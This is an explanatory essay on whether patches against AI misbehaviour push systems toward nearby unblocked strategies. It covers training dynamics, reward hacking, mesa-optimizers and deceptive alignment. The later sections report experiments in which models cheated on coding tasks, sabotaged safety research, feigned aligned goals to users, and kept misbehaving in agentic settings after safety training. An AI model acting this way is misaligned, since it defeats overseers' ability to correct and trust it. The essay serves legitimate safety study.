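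Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, broadly agreed with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), though he thought the issue was more complex than Shah had presented it. He later lost confidence in two definitions his post relied on, but not in its main point. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez called Shah's argument technically sound but said it left out an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

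Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments can count against behaviour they don't rule out. By goal-directed behaviour she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The taxi passenger illustrates how a force towards such behaviour might work. The passenger could become coherent either by ranking the cities consistently or by coming to value the rides for their own sake. But a passenger who already cares about cities and money, and notices that $150 is missing, has a reason to fix the ranking and none to start valuing the rides.

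AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's point that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, but still finds some pressure towards goal-directedness. That pressure could be weak. It acts only on an agent that already cares about outcomes to some extent, and only where inconsistency leaves the agent worse off. For example, a coding assistant that nobody tries to exploit is no worse off for being exploitable.

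### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the coherence argument on other grounds in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety often claim that theorems prove an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves this.

The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

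- **Completeness.** For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the agent's preference between them. The choices between $1 million and $5 million violate this axiom.
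- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

Neither money pumps nor dominated strategies appear in the theorem. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Defenders of expected utility therefore need separate money-pump arguments for the axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson finds the arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, but has a weaker case for continuity. Thornley notes that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

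Completeness is a substantive assumption. Suppose someone has no preference between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. Adding a dollar to either pot would make them prefer it, so they were indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with any such gap has incomplete preferences, so it doesn't maximize expected utility.

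An exploiter could try to use the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg without the dollar. It never made a swap it disliked, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and it can reason backwards from later choices, then this policy protects it from every money pump against completeness and never makes it act against its preferences.

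A defender of coherence might answer that the policy adds assumptions of its own. They might also argue that an agent with one small gap would behave almost exactly like a maximizer, but an agent with many gaps could behave quite differently. Thornley has shown that a capable agent could avoid obvious waste without maximizing expected utility, but not that training would produce such an agent.

His objection affects some of Yudkowsky's concepts more than others. An AI that strictly prefers giving people cocaine to every acceptable option will still switch to cocaine after a ban on heroin, even if it can't rank many other pairs of options. Incomplete preferences could matter more for the shutdown button, since an agent with a preferential gap between a press and no press may have no reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

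### The argument from hard tasks

A separate argument for expecting maximizers starts from the work people want AI to do. In a written discussion from November 2021, Shah and Yudkowsky reviewed a version that Yudkowsky had given Ngo. In Shah's summary, making a plan with a very large effect on the world requires forecasting what might happen, considering possible obstacles and searching for ways around them. A system that relied on a long list of shallow rules would go off course too soon. Developers will eventually select for this kind of reasoning because they select AI systems that can do impressive things, but this selection doesn't determine which goals the plans serve. Yudkowsky corrected parts of the summary and objected to Shah calling this his main argument, since he had adapted the argument to Ngo's questions.

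This argument bears more directly on patches than money pumps do. A system that is good at getting around obstacles may treat a ban as another obstacle, but it won't necessarily do so, just as a locksmith who can open almost any door may have no wish to enter a neighbour's house. The argument gives a reason to expect capable systems to search well, but the nearest unblocked strategy also requires their goals to conflict with the purpose of the ban.

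Ngo suggested several ways to avoid the danger. People might use less general or less agentic systems to help with alignment research, or build systems that only state plans for people to carry out. Developers might constrain how a system reasons, or have the system aim for plans with certain properties, such as deference to the user, instead of outcomes in the world.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to do better alignment research would be dangerous because the work itself is powerful, however the AI does it. He also did not think leaving the plans to people would help much if those plans were powerful enough to save the world. In his example, an AI designs molecular machines with megabytes of instructions that no human could check. According to Shah's summary, Yudkowsky considered constraints and deference possible but difficult, because they tend to weaken the reasoning that makes the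 plans effective.

Shah agreed that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning and that people will build systems that produce such plans. But he expected AI systems' rules of thumb to gradually become less shallow, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, programmers will probably see many weak attempts to get around a patch before they face a dangerous one. He also thought developers had a real chance of ending up with an AI whose goals were good enough, even without much effort on alignment.

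Ngo had also asked for impressive predictions that Yudkowsky's theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky thought this request confused two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity predicts where planets will be, whereas calculus and probability theory are tools for reasoning. He thought the right question was how anyone knows that a real system comes close to the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. He wasn't sure that "consequentialism" was precise enough to support predictions, and he compared it with George Soros's theory of reflexivity. Yudkowsky's question frames the dispute well, but answering it requires evidence from the systems themselves, and the argument from hard tasks provides very little.

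### Positions since 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, in Joe Carlsmith's reconstruction, that current techniques produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour in training, rather than one tidy goal. A superintelligent AI of this kind would then take over the world and optimize very hard for whatever it most wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares thus expect that an AI with messy origins can still become a near-complete maximizer later.

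In a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who was speaking for himself, said he was unimpressed by this argument from coherence and thought it had been too influential. He attributed much of the pessimism about AI to picturing it as something that optimizes a utility function, and much of the optimism to picturing it as a policy. A policy can take any shape, while optimization pushes towards extremes where a proxy and its target diverge.

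Carlsmith suggests that a safe AI might refuse certain actions the way an honest person refuses to lie, even when lying once now would save them from lying five times later. An AI that refused to resist shutdown in this way would reject each act of resistance, without trying to minimize the total amount of resistance in the world. Carlsmith doubts that small errors in this kind of refusal would be disastrous, since people with slightly different ideas of honesty may all be safe to deal with. He points out that writers have argued at length that values are fragile, but haven't made a comparable argument about the willingness to accept correction.

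He also discussed the nearest unblocked strategy, under a version of its old name. He conceded that an AI that optimizes for long-term consequences will look for ways around the strategies its makers have blocked, so its refusals would have to cover enough of the neighbouring strategies. He wasn't convinced that this would be very hard. The difficulty probably depends on how the AI produces its plans. If a powerful planner proposes actions and refusals only remove some of them, the planner's best remaining action may be one that the refusals should have covered. The refusals then work much like Yudkowsky's penalties. They are safer if the AI's ordinary habits rarely produce plans near the boundary of what it refuses.

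An audience member similarly said that an image classifier may do well on unfamiliar pictures, but a search for pictures that fool it soon succeeds, and future AIs may search much more. Carlsmith agreed that intense search was a reason for concern, but said that if you ask ChatGPT for the most catlike picture possible, it just draws a cat. This is weak reassurance, because asking ChatGPT for a picture doesn't make it search all possible images for the one that scores highest.

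Others doubt that training leads towards maximizers. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that humans and other animals are not strongly coherent, and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce agents that are. In early 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to the assumption that an AI must pursue a single, narrow goal in a clean, consequentialist way. He wrote that his company's researchers had found AI models to be far more psychologically complex.

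A programming agent that chooses whatever makes the software most likely to get written has some reason to seize more computers or stop people from interrupting it. If training has instead shaped the agent to do the kinds of things that produce good code, it might understand the argument for seizing computers and still not act on it. It may also be less likely to look for ways around a ban.

Even if Amodei is right about current models, the argument from hard tasks still applies to later ones. People rely on practised habits for most of their work, but landing people on the Moon took explicit planning. If AI systems that plan around obstacles can do more valuable work, some developers will have a reason to train for that ability, even if others hold back.

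## What a patch does in a system trained by gradient descent

In Yudkowsky's story, the programmers subtract 100 utilons from every plan to administer heroin, and the AI then compares all its options again. Programmers can't patch a language model this way because it contains no utility function they could edit. Developers change its behaviour by training it further. Whether the model then moves to a substitute depends on whether some process is still searching for behaviour that scores well.

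The training process, which adjusts parameters to increase reward, could perform such a search. So could the trained model, if it plans while it works, and the developers, who try one fix after another until their model passes its tests.

### One penalty, step by step

Suppose a school uses a language model to comment on pupils' essays. Its reward depends partly on how pleased the pupils are, and it has started calling weak essays brilliant. The developers add a penalty for that. Three kinds of comment matter in what follows:

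- **A** is honest advice about what to improve.
- **X** calls a weak essay brilliant, which the developers now penalize.
- **X′** tells the writer of a weak essay that they have a rare gift, which the penalty doesn't cover.

In each round of training, the model writes comments on a batch of essays, and a scoring program gives each comment a reward, which is now negative for X. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the penalized comments less likely.

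Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out what one such step does to the model's choice of its next word. The model gives each possible word v a score z(v) and converts the scores into probabilities π(v). If training penalizes the word y, the scores change in these proportions:

Δz(y) ∝ −π(y) × (1 − π(y))

Δz(v) ∝ +π(v) × π(y) for every other word v

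When X is penalized, the score of every alternative rises in proportion to how likely it already was. Suppose the three comments are single words, and the model currently chooses A 60 per cent of the time, X 30 per cent and X′ 10 per cent. After one large step, it chooses A 67.5 per cent of the time, X 22.8 per cent and X′ 9.7 per cent. X′ has become slightly less likely, although nobody penalized it, because A's score rose much more. If X′ had started at 60 per cent and A at 10, X′ would have risen to 67.5 per cent and A, the honest advice, would have fallen to 9.7.

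A maximizer that loses its best option switches to the next best, but a single penalty in training moves probability towards whatever the model already tends to do. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the penalized output was already unlikely. This helps developers if the model's usual behaviour is good. For example, Zhu and colleagues raised one model's score on a mathematics test from 63.2 to 75.7 per cent by penalizing wrong answers without rewarding right ones.

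The penalty also covers less than Yudkowsky's, which applies to every plan in its category, including plans the AI hasn't thought of yet. Training can penalize only what the model writes, so the penalty has no further effect once the model stops writing X. Rewards are limited in the same way, because X′ can't be scored until the model writes it. If the model writes X′ once in 10,000 comments on average, a batch of 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it, but it will almost certainly appear within 100,000 comments.

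Real training mixes penalties with rewards, so the effect of a single step is a poor guide to the result of a whole run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured at many points during training whether penalties were pushing a model towards the answers it finally gave. When they trained with penalties alone, the push was steady. In PPO and GRPO, two common methods of reinforcement learning, the penalties mostly opposed the rewards and had no stable direction of their own. The essay model's final behaviour therefore depends largely on which comments continue to earn the most reward.

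### The charge for changing

Developers often charge a model for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same model before reward training. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the reference p:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / p(y))

This is zero if the two behave identically, and it grows as π does more of what p rarely did. Training then tries to maximize average reward minus the charge:

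Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × KL(π‖p)

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and β sets the price of change. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing. As the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows, this means that r(y) − β ln(π(y)/p(y)) must be the same for every output. Rearranging gives

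π*(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

Dividing the formula for X′ by the formula for A removes Z:

π*(X′) / π*(A) = (p(X′) / p(A)) × e^((r(X′) − r(A))/β)

X′ is therefore more likely than A exactly when

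r(X′) − r(A) > β × ln(p(A) / p(X′))

Suppose the reference model gives honest advice 90 per cent of the time and mentions a rare gift 0.01 per cent of the time. The natural logarithm of their ratio, 9,000, is about 9.1, so X′ has to earn at least 9.1β more reward than A to overtake it. For Yudkowsky's maximizer, any lead was enough. This difference disappears as β approaches zero. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the policy then concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the reference model could produce. An output to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward.

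Penalizing X lowers its share and raises the shares of A and X′ by the same factor, so the penalty doesn't affect which of those two is more common. If X′ dominates after the ban, it already had a larger share than A before the ban, but X was so common that nobody noticed.

The following invented figures show how much the result depends on β. The reward is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for X′. For X, it is 1 before the ban and −1 after it. The reference model produces X in the remaining 9.99 per cent of cases.

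| β | Lead that X′ needs | X before the ban | A after the ban | X after the ban | X′ after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 15.5% | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 94.2% | 99.4% | Almost 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 99.9% | 75.1% | Almost 0 | 24.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

When β is 0.1, the patch works as the developers hoped and the model gives advice instead of flattery, but when β is 0.01, the model switches to another kind of flattery. But a high β also makes the model keep more of its old habits, including some of the behaviour that the developers penalized.

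Developers often set the coefficient of the KL penalty low. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as commonly used. With that coefficient, X′ would need a reward lead of less than 0.01. If the reference model finds two outputs equally likely, a lead of 0.1 makes the better-rewarded one more than 10⁴³ times as likely. Zhu and colleagues note that developers training models to reason often make the penalty tiny or drop it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the penalty only opposes a pressure that comes from maximizing average reward, so developers have to tune it carefully.

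The threshold is also lower in a domain that offers many strategies. If there are 100 different ways to flatter the pupil, each as rare and as well rewarded as X′, together they make up 1 per cent of the reference model's comments. Flattery then becomes more likely than honest advice once its reward is higher by only 4.5β. The KL penalty is also a looser restraint than a quantilizer, which never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the KL penalty can let an action become up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely.

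GX-Chen and colleagues point out that if two outputs earn the same reward, the best policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference model, however small β is. If the developers changed the reward so that flattery earned no more than advice, X′ would therefore stay 9,000 times rarer than A. Like Whidden's higher threshold in Pokémon Red, this change repairs the measure instead of blocking one way of exploiting it.

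All this describes the best possible policy, and training doesn't reach it. Maier and colleagues use the term "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the common belief that a trained model fully satisfies its training objective. They give three reasons why the belief is false:

- The network may be unable to represent the ideal policy.
- Its training data are a limited sample of the situations it will meet.
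- The algorithm stops before it has found the best parameters.

These errors can help the developers, since a run that stops early may never reach X′. They can also leave X in place for essays unlike those in the training data. Training is thus a kind of search that Arbital's preconditions allow for, so the nearest unblocked strategy argument applies to it. The result, however, depends on β, the model's earlier tendencies and how long training lasts.

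### How a penalty spreads

The KL formula lets the probability of each output change separately. In a network, the same parameters affect many outputs, so a penalty on one comment also changes others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses an approximation by Ren and Sutherland to describe how training on one prompt, s, affects the model's answer y′ to another, s′. In simplified notation, it is

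Δ log π(y′ | s′) ≈ −η × C(s′) × K(s′, s) × G(s, y)

G is the push the training example gives to the scores for s, and η is the step size. K measures how much the parameters that affect s also affect s′, and C converts changes in scores into changes in log probability. If K is close to zero, training can change the model's comments on one essay without changing its comments on the other. If K is large, training on one essay also changes the comments on the other.

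A toy example shows how this could protect against X′ even if nobody thought of X′ in advance. Suppose a comment's score is the sum of the strengths of its features. X combines "please the reader" with "use the word brilliant", while X′ combines "please the reader" with "mention a gift". Penalizing X lowers the strength of both its features, say by 3 points each. The score of X then falls by 6 points and the score of X′ falls by 3, which makes X′ about 20 times less likely relative to A.

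This reverses Yudkowsky's prediction that a maximizer with an edited utility function will most likely replace a blocked behaviour with the one most like it. In a network with shared features, a penalty on X suppresses the most similar behaviour more than any other except X itself. A substitute is more likely to survive if it gets reward through features that X didn't use.

Developers can't easily tell which behaviours those are. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studied cases where training a model to prefer one response over another makes even the preferred response less likely. It traced this effect to similarity between the network's internal representations of the two responses. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not reliably predict the effect. Two compliments that look almost identical to a teacher might have very different representations inside the network.

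A patch can also weaken good behaviour. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalizing wrong answers to mathematics problems can hold back correct answers, particularly when the wrong ones were partly right. Chatbots that have learned to refuse dangerous requests sometimes refuse harmless ones with similar wording. The essay model might likewise stop praising good essays. Yudkowsky's programmers faced a similar problem in wording a patch to spare the nicer psychiatric hospitals, but they could read what the patch covered.

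### How further training can undo the protection

Suppose the developers go on to train the essay model on other tasks, such as answering pupils' questions politely. "Please the reader" earns reward in those tasks, so it returns to its original strength. "Use the word brilliant" earns no reward and stays 3 points down. X therefore remains 3 points below its original score, but X′ is back at its original score, even though the model may never have produced X′ during this further training. The penalty's effect is now limited to what its wording covers, because the further training reversed the part of the effect that was reducing reward on other tasks.

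Training can also bring X′ back directly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows that, under idealized conditions, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a constant rate. In the simplest case, with no penalty for changing the policy, that rate is the difference between their rewards. The log-probability of X′ starts 9.1 below that of A, and X′ earns 0.4 more reward, so it takes about 23 units of training to catch up. If a penalty on X has also lowered X′ by another 3, catching up takes about 30 units, so the spillover delays the return of X′ by about a third but does not prevent it.

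With a KL term, the outcome depends on which model the developers use as the reference. If they keep the original one, the best policy is the same as before, and enough training will erase the spillover. If they use the patched model instead, X′ needs a lead of 12.1β rather than 9.1β. At β = 0.05, its share after the ban is then 1.6 per cent rather than 24.9 per cent. Changing the reference preserves what the model learned from the penalty, along with whatever else it has learned by then, good or bad.

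### Learning from many patches

Penalizing a network in one case can change its behavior in others, but the network doesn't infer why the penalty was imposed. Stuart Armstrong proposed that an AI should try to infer the reason. In his example, a cleaning robot rushing through its job knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and eventually have separate rules for red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with enamel decoration. Armstrong suggested treating these rules as examples from which the robot could learn a general rule against breaking vases.

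Armstrong points out that even the first rule requires some learning, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. He hoped that learning could go much further, so that an AI given enough patches of various kinds would infer restrictions very different from the patches, such as not imprisoning small children.

A Bayesian version shows how quickly this might work. Suppose the robot considers three explanations for its designers' rules:

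- They object to breaking any vase.
- They object to some colours and not others, with a 50 per cent chance for each colour.
- They object only to breakages they notice.

It gives these starting probabilities of 45, 45 and 10 per cent. Then it breaks vases of five different colours while people are watching, and gets a new rule each time. All five rules were certain under the first and last explanations, but had a probability of 1 in 32 under the explanation about colours. The robot's updated probabilities are about 80, 2 and 18 per cent. A robot that followed each rule literally would still have no reason to spare a sixth colour, but this one is nearly certain that colour doesn't matter.

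However, the probability that only noticed breakages count has also risen, from 10 to 18 per cent. More rules of the same kind will never lower it, because they are just as likely under this explanation as under the one people want. To distinguish the two explanations, the designers would need to find breakages that the robot had thought nobody would notice, and object to those as well.

Armstrong left open whether people can supply patches with enough depth for an AI to infer most of the others without learning to manipulate the people who supply them. In the discussion of his proposal, one reader argued that learned image recognition generalizes well and that a loophole often requires a more complicated model of the world. For example, "don't break white vases" is more complicated than "don't break vases". Someone pointed out in reply that the simpler model is sometimes the bad one. If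 people give rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest description of what they reward.

Another reader thought the vase example unfair to designers, because a system that can learn a complicated idea of reward could presumably learn from patches at the same level. A grandfather who shouts at a child for breaking a white vase doesn't expect the child to break a blue one next, and he might show the child a safer way to sweep. This criticism of the example is fair, and language models do interpret instructions broadly. But it assumes that the system shares the grandfather's idea of what went wrong, and Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed about that assumption.

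### Whether a trained model seeks reward

The training process performs the search described so far, so the search ends when training does. After that, the nearest unblocked strategy problem can continue only if the model itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. The obvious candidate for that goal is reward. If the model's goal is to get as much reward as possible, changing the reward is much like editing a utility function.

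In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target. He claimed that reinforcement learning will not usually produce systems that value their reward signal above all else, and that reward is the wrong kind of thing to be a utility function. A utility function ranks outcomes, while reward changes a network by strengthening the computations that led to the reward, which makes them more likely to run in similar situations.

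Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press changes the network by strengthening the computations the robot is using at the time, which are those that recognise rubbish, grasp it and carry it. Once the robot learns how the button works, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would. No earlier reward strengthened a wish for button presses, and a robot that cares about clearing rubbish can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about something else.

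Turner anticipated the reply that training selects whatever gets the most reward. He answered that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in every training maze is a red object, wanting to reach red objects explains the system's success as well as wanting reward does. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. He also rejected an appeal to theorems that some learning algorithms find the best policy, because those theorems assume a learner that tries everything, whereas a person can decide not to try cocaine.

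If Turner is right, a penalty on X weakens the computations that produced X, and the essay model has no general desire for reward that would make it look for a replacement. A replacement can still appear, because the penalty may leave some of those computations intact. If the model has learned to please the reader, and the penalty only discourages the word "brilliant", pleasing the reader remains its criterion after the patch.

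Turner limited his claim to methods like PPO, which adjust a policy directly. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The strongest cases are systems that predict the reward of possible plans and choose the plan with the highest prediction. For those systems, editing the reward predictor resembles editing a utility function, and Yudkowsky's argument applies with little change. Another commenter suggested separating what the training algorithm optimizes from what the trained policy optimizes. This removes some of the disagreement, because reward can be the algorithm's target without being a goal of the policy.

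Turner later gave up part of his case. He had reasoned that a system early in training wouldn't know about reward, so there would be no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. By 2025, he thought it more likely than before that a model would seek reward directly, though he still predicted that ordinary training alone wouldn't produce this.

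Turner also distinguished two behaviors that people call reward hacking: optimizing reward, as when a model tampers with its reward signal for its own sake, and exploiting a badly specified task, as when a model writes the expected test answers into a program. His original argument concerned only reward optimization. The nearest unblocked strategy requires only that a model exploit a badly specified task, so Turner's argument, even if correct, is not a reason to expect patches to hold.

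### Optimizers that training might produce

A model that doesn't seek reward could still search for ways to achieve a goal of its own. Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed a theory of this possibility in 2019. In their terms, the training process is the base optimizer, and a mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself searches through possible plans and ranks them by an internal criterion, the mesa-objective. Training favours such a network because its plans earn reward, so the mesa-objective has to agree with the reward only in the situations that training covers.

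Training might produce such a network because search is a compact way to handle varied problems. A network that has to solve a few mazes can store the routes, but for millions of mazes, a general method for finding routes takes up less room than a list. This argument is about what gradient descent can find, while the similar argument from hard tasks is about what developers would like to have.

For a learned optimizer, everything depends on which part of it a patch changes. Suppose the essay model plans its comments by asking what would make the pupil happiest. A penalty on X could have any of these effects:

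- It weakens the criterion, so the model cares less about making pupils happy and more about giving good advice.
- It removes "brilliant" from the options the planner considers but leaves the criterion alone.
- It teaches the planner that calling an essay brilliant leads to correction.

Only the first effect protects against X′. After the second, the model is in the same position as Yudkowsky's AI after the ban on heroin, and it will choose whichever remaining comment makes the pupil happiest. The third also leaves the criterion intact, and gives the model a reason to hide X as well as to replace it. Gradient descent can produce any of these effects, because it changes whatever makes X less likely in the training examples. Rewards from other tasks may also restore the criterion afterwards, as they restored "please the reader".

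Hubinger and colleagues used the third effect to explain how training could produce deception. For this to happen, they argued, the model must have a goal that extends beyond the current training step, understand that training will change it if it performs badly, and expect the threat of change to end. Such a model would perform well in training to protect its goal, which would be a treacherous turn that nobody programmed.

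Training can produce at least modest forms of internal search. Maier and colleagues cite research in which networks learned to run their own optimization algorithms while processing a prompt. Maier and colleagues also use "inner misalignment" for any difference between the ideal policy and the one training delivers, which covers many failures that involve no search. For example, a vision model that recognises insects by the leaves behind them has learned the wrong cue, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Neither kind of evidence is nearly enough to show that a model has a lasting goal.

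Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who has worked with Turner, objects to the comparison with evolution, which both Hubinger and Yudkowsky have used to show that an optimizer can produce minds with different goals from its own. He argues that evolution shaped only people's genes, and through them the process by which people learn, whereas developers train the whole system directly. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to reinforce, but a language model learns about human values from its training text. Early humans also had no ice cream, so evolution could not select against a taste for it, but developers who see a system seeking the equivalent of ice cream can train it not to.

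Pope's reply shows that developers have tools that evolution lacked, so the comparison with evolution is weak evidence for Hubinger's theory. The reply doesn't settle whether a patch would work, because Pope assumes that developers notice the preference for ice cream and that training against it also changes the taste for sugar and fat. If training changes only the response to ice cream, the system may prefer another food high in sugar and fat, such as milkshakes.

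The argument therefore applies to the trained model only if the model plans, its plans serve a criterion that conflicts with the purpose of the patch, and that criterion survives the training that removed X. Knowing the reward function is not enough to tell whether these conditions hold, because the same rewards are compatible with both a planner and a collection of habits.

### Developers who keep whatever works

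The developers' own search does not depend on any of these assumptions about AI. Suppose they have many possible fixes for the flattery, such as rewording the penalty, changing the training data, raising β or adding a written instruction. They try these one at a time and keep the first that makes the model pass their tests, which look for comments that call weak essays brilliant.

Suppose 10 per cent of the possible fixes would make the model honest, 5 per cent would turn the flattery into a form that the tests miss, and 85 per cent would visibly fail. The chance that a fix that passes the tests has only hidden the problem is then 5/15, or one in three. Trying more fixes makes the developers more likely to find one that passes, but does not change this proportion. If they improve the tests to catch half of the disguised flattery, the chance falls to 2.5/12.5, or one in five.

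This search meets Arbital's preconditions almost perfectly because the developers choose fixes for their consequences, a model can behave in too many ways to list, and passing the tests is only a proxy for good behaviour. Arbital similarly warns that pressure to have a system without "immediately visible problems" today will not produce advanced systems that stay safe as they become more capable.

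The model in this example can be arbitrarily simple, with no goal or ability to plan. It may never have produced X′ before the developers selected the version that does. A fix that hides the problem may also take less work than one that removes it, in which case hurried developers will find it first. They can reduce the risk by keeping some tests secret from the people who design the fixes and using those tests only once, at the end.

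## Evidence from models whose misbehaviour was trained away

Suppose developers train the essay model to stop flattering pupils, and it then passes their tests. It may have switched to a kind of flattery that the fix doesn't cover, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts. It may have stopped only in situations like those in the new training and kept flattering pupils everywhere else. Or the fix may have worked broadly, even in situations its designers hadn't considered. Experiments on real language models since 2025 include examples of each outcome.

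### Penalties added one at a time

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to Yudkowsky's story of repeated patches. Baldo and colleagues trained a language model to reply to patients as a counsellor and to write short stories. The reward came from reward models that predicted which replies psychologists would prefer and which stories readers would prefer. They also scored the model on separate benchmarks to estimate real quality, and counted it as reward hacking if the reward kept rising while the benchmark score fell.

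In some runs, the reward model's score was the whole reward. In others, a second language model read a sample of 32 responses every five training steps, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and wrote at most one new penalty. A third model checked every response against the current list. The reward then became

r = s − 0.5 × n

where s is the reward model's score for a response and n is the number of penalties the response triggers. As in the happiness example, the original measure stays in place and the penalties only subtract from it.

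| Task | Penalties | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | No | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Yes | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | No | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | Yes | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With penalties, the models received lower scores from the reward model but did better on the benchmarks. So repeated patching worked quite well, as long as the second model kept looking for new habits. For the counselling task, the second model wrote 20 penalties. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones became much rarer but lasted until the end.

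Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. With penalties, it grew in the same way until one of them explicitly covered that opening. The earlier penalties had not suppressed the habit, so features shared within the network gave little protection here. They had not caused it either, since it spread just as readily without them. The result supports the assumption that a patch covers only what its wording covers, but it is not a case of a model moving to a substitute.

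Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They made about 15,000 new pairs of counselling replies. In each pair, they marked a well-scored reply that triggered no penalties as better than a reply that triggered at least one penalty. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so examples. When they trained a counsellor against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The counsellor's bad habits were mostly different from the earlier ones.

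This is good evidence of patch resistance, because correcting the known flaws in a proxy left other flaws for training to exploit. It is weaker evidence that training finds the "nearest" unblocked strategy, because the new behaviours didn't closely resemble the old ones. The retrained reward model may also have had flaws that the original lacked.

The benchmarks used other language models as judges, so they are proxies too. The system is also unlikely to penalise a habit until it is fairly common. It kept a proposed penalty only if the habit appeared in responses to at least two prompts. A habit found in 1 per cent of responses would appear at least twice in a sample of 32 only about 4 per cent of the time.

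Penalties also worked in the *Countdown-Code* environment, where a program can catch every instance of cheating. When researchers penalized a model that had already learned to cheat, its genuine success rate recovered and kept improving. Removing every example of cheating from the earlier training data worked even better, and cheating stayed close to zero throughout reinforcement learning.

### Safety training that worked in chat

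In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that the models could pass without solving. The models that learned to cheat this way also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. They sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces much broader misbehaviour.

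Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, described one of Anthropic's examples in an interview with Qureshi (2026). When a user asked the model about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user it wanted to be a helpful assistant. This is some evidence against Turner's original expectation that trained systems wouldn't value reward itself, although the goals a model describes may not be what produces its behaviour.

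Anthropic then gave the models ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests. In tests where the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, up to 70 per cent of the original misalignment remained. The safety training had changed behaviour mainly in the kind of situation it covered.

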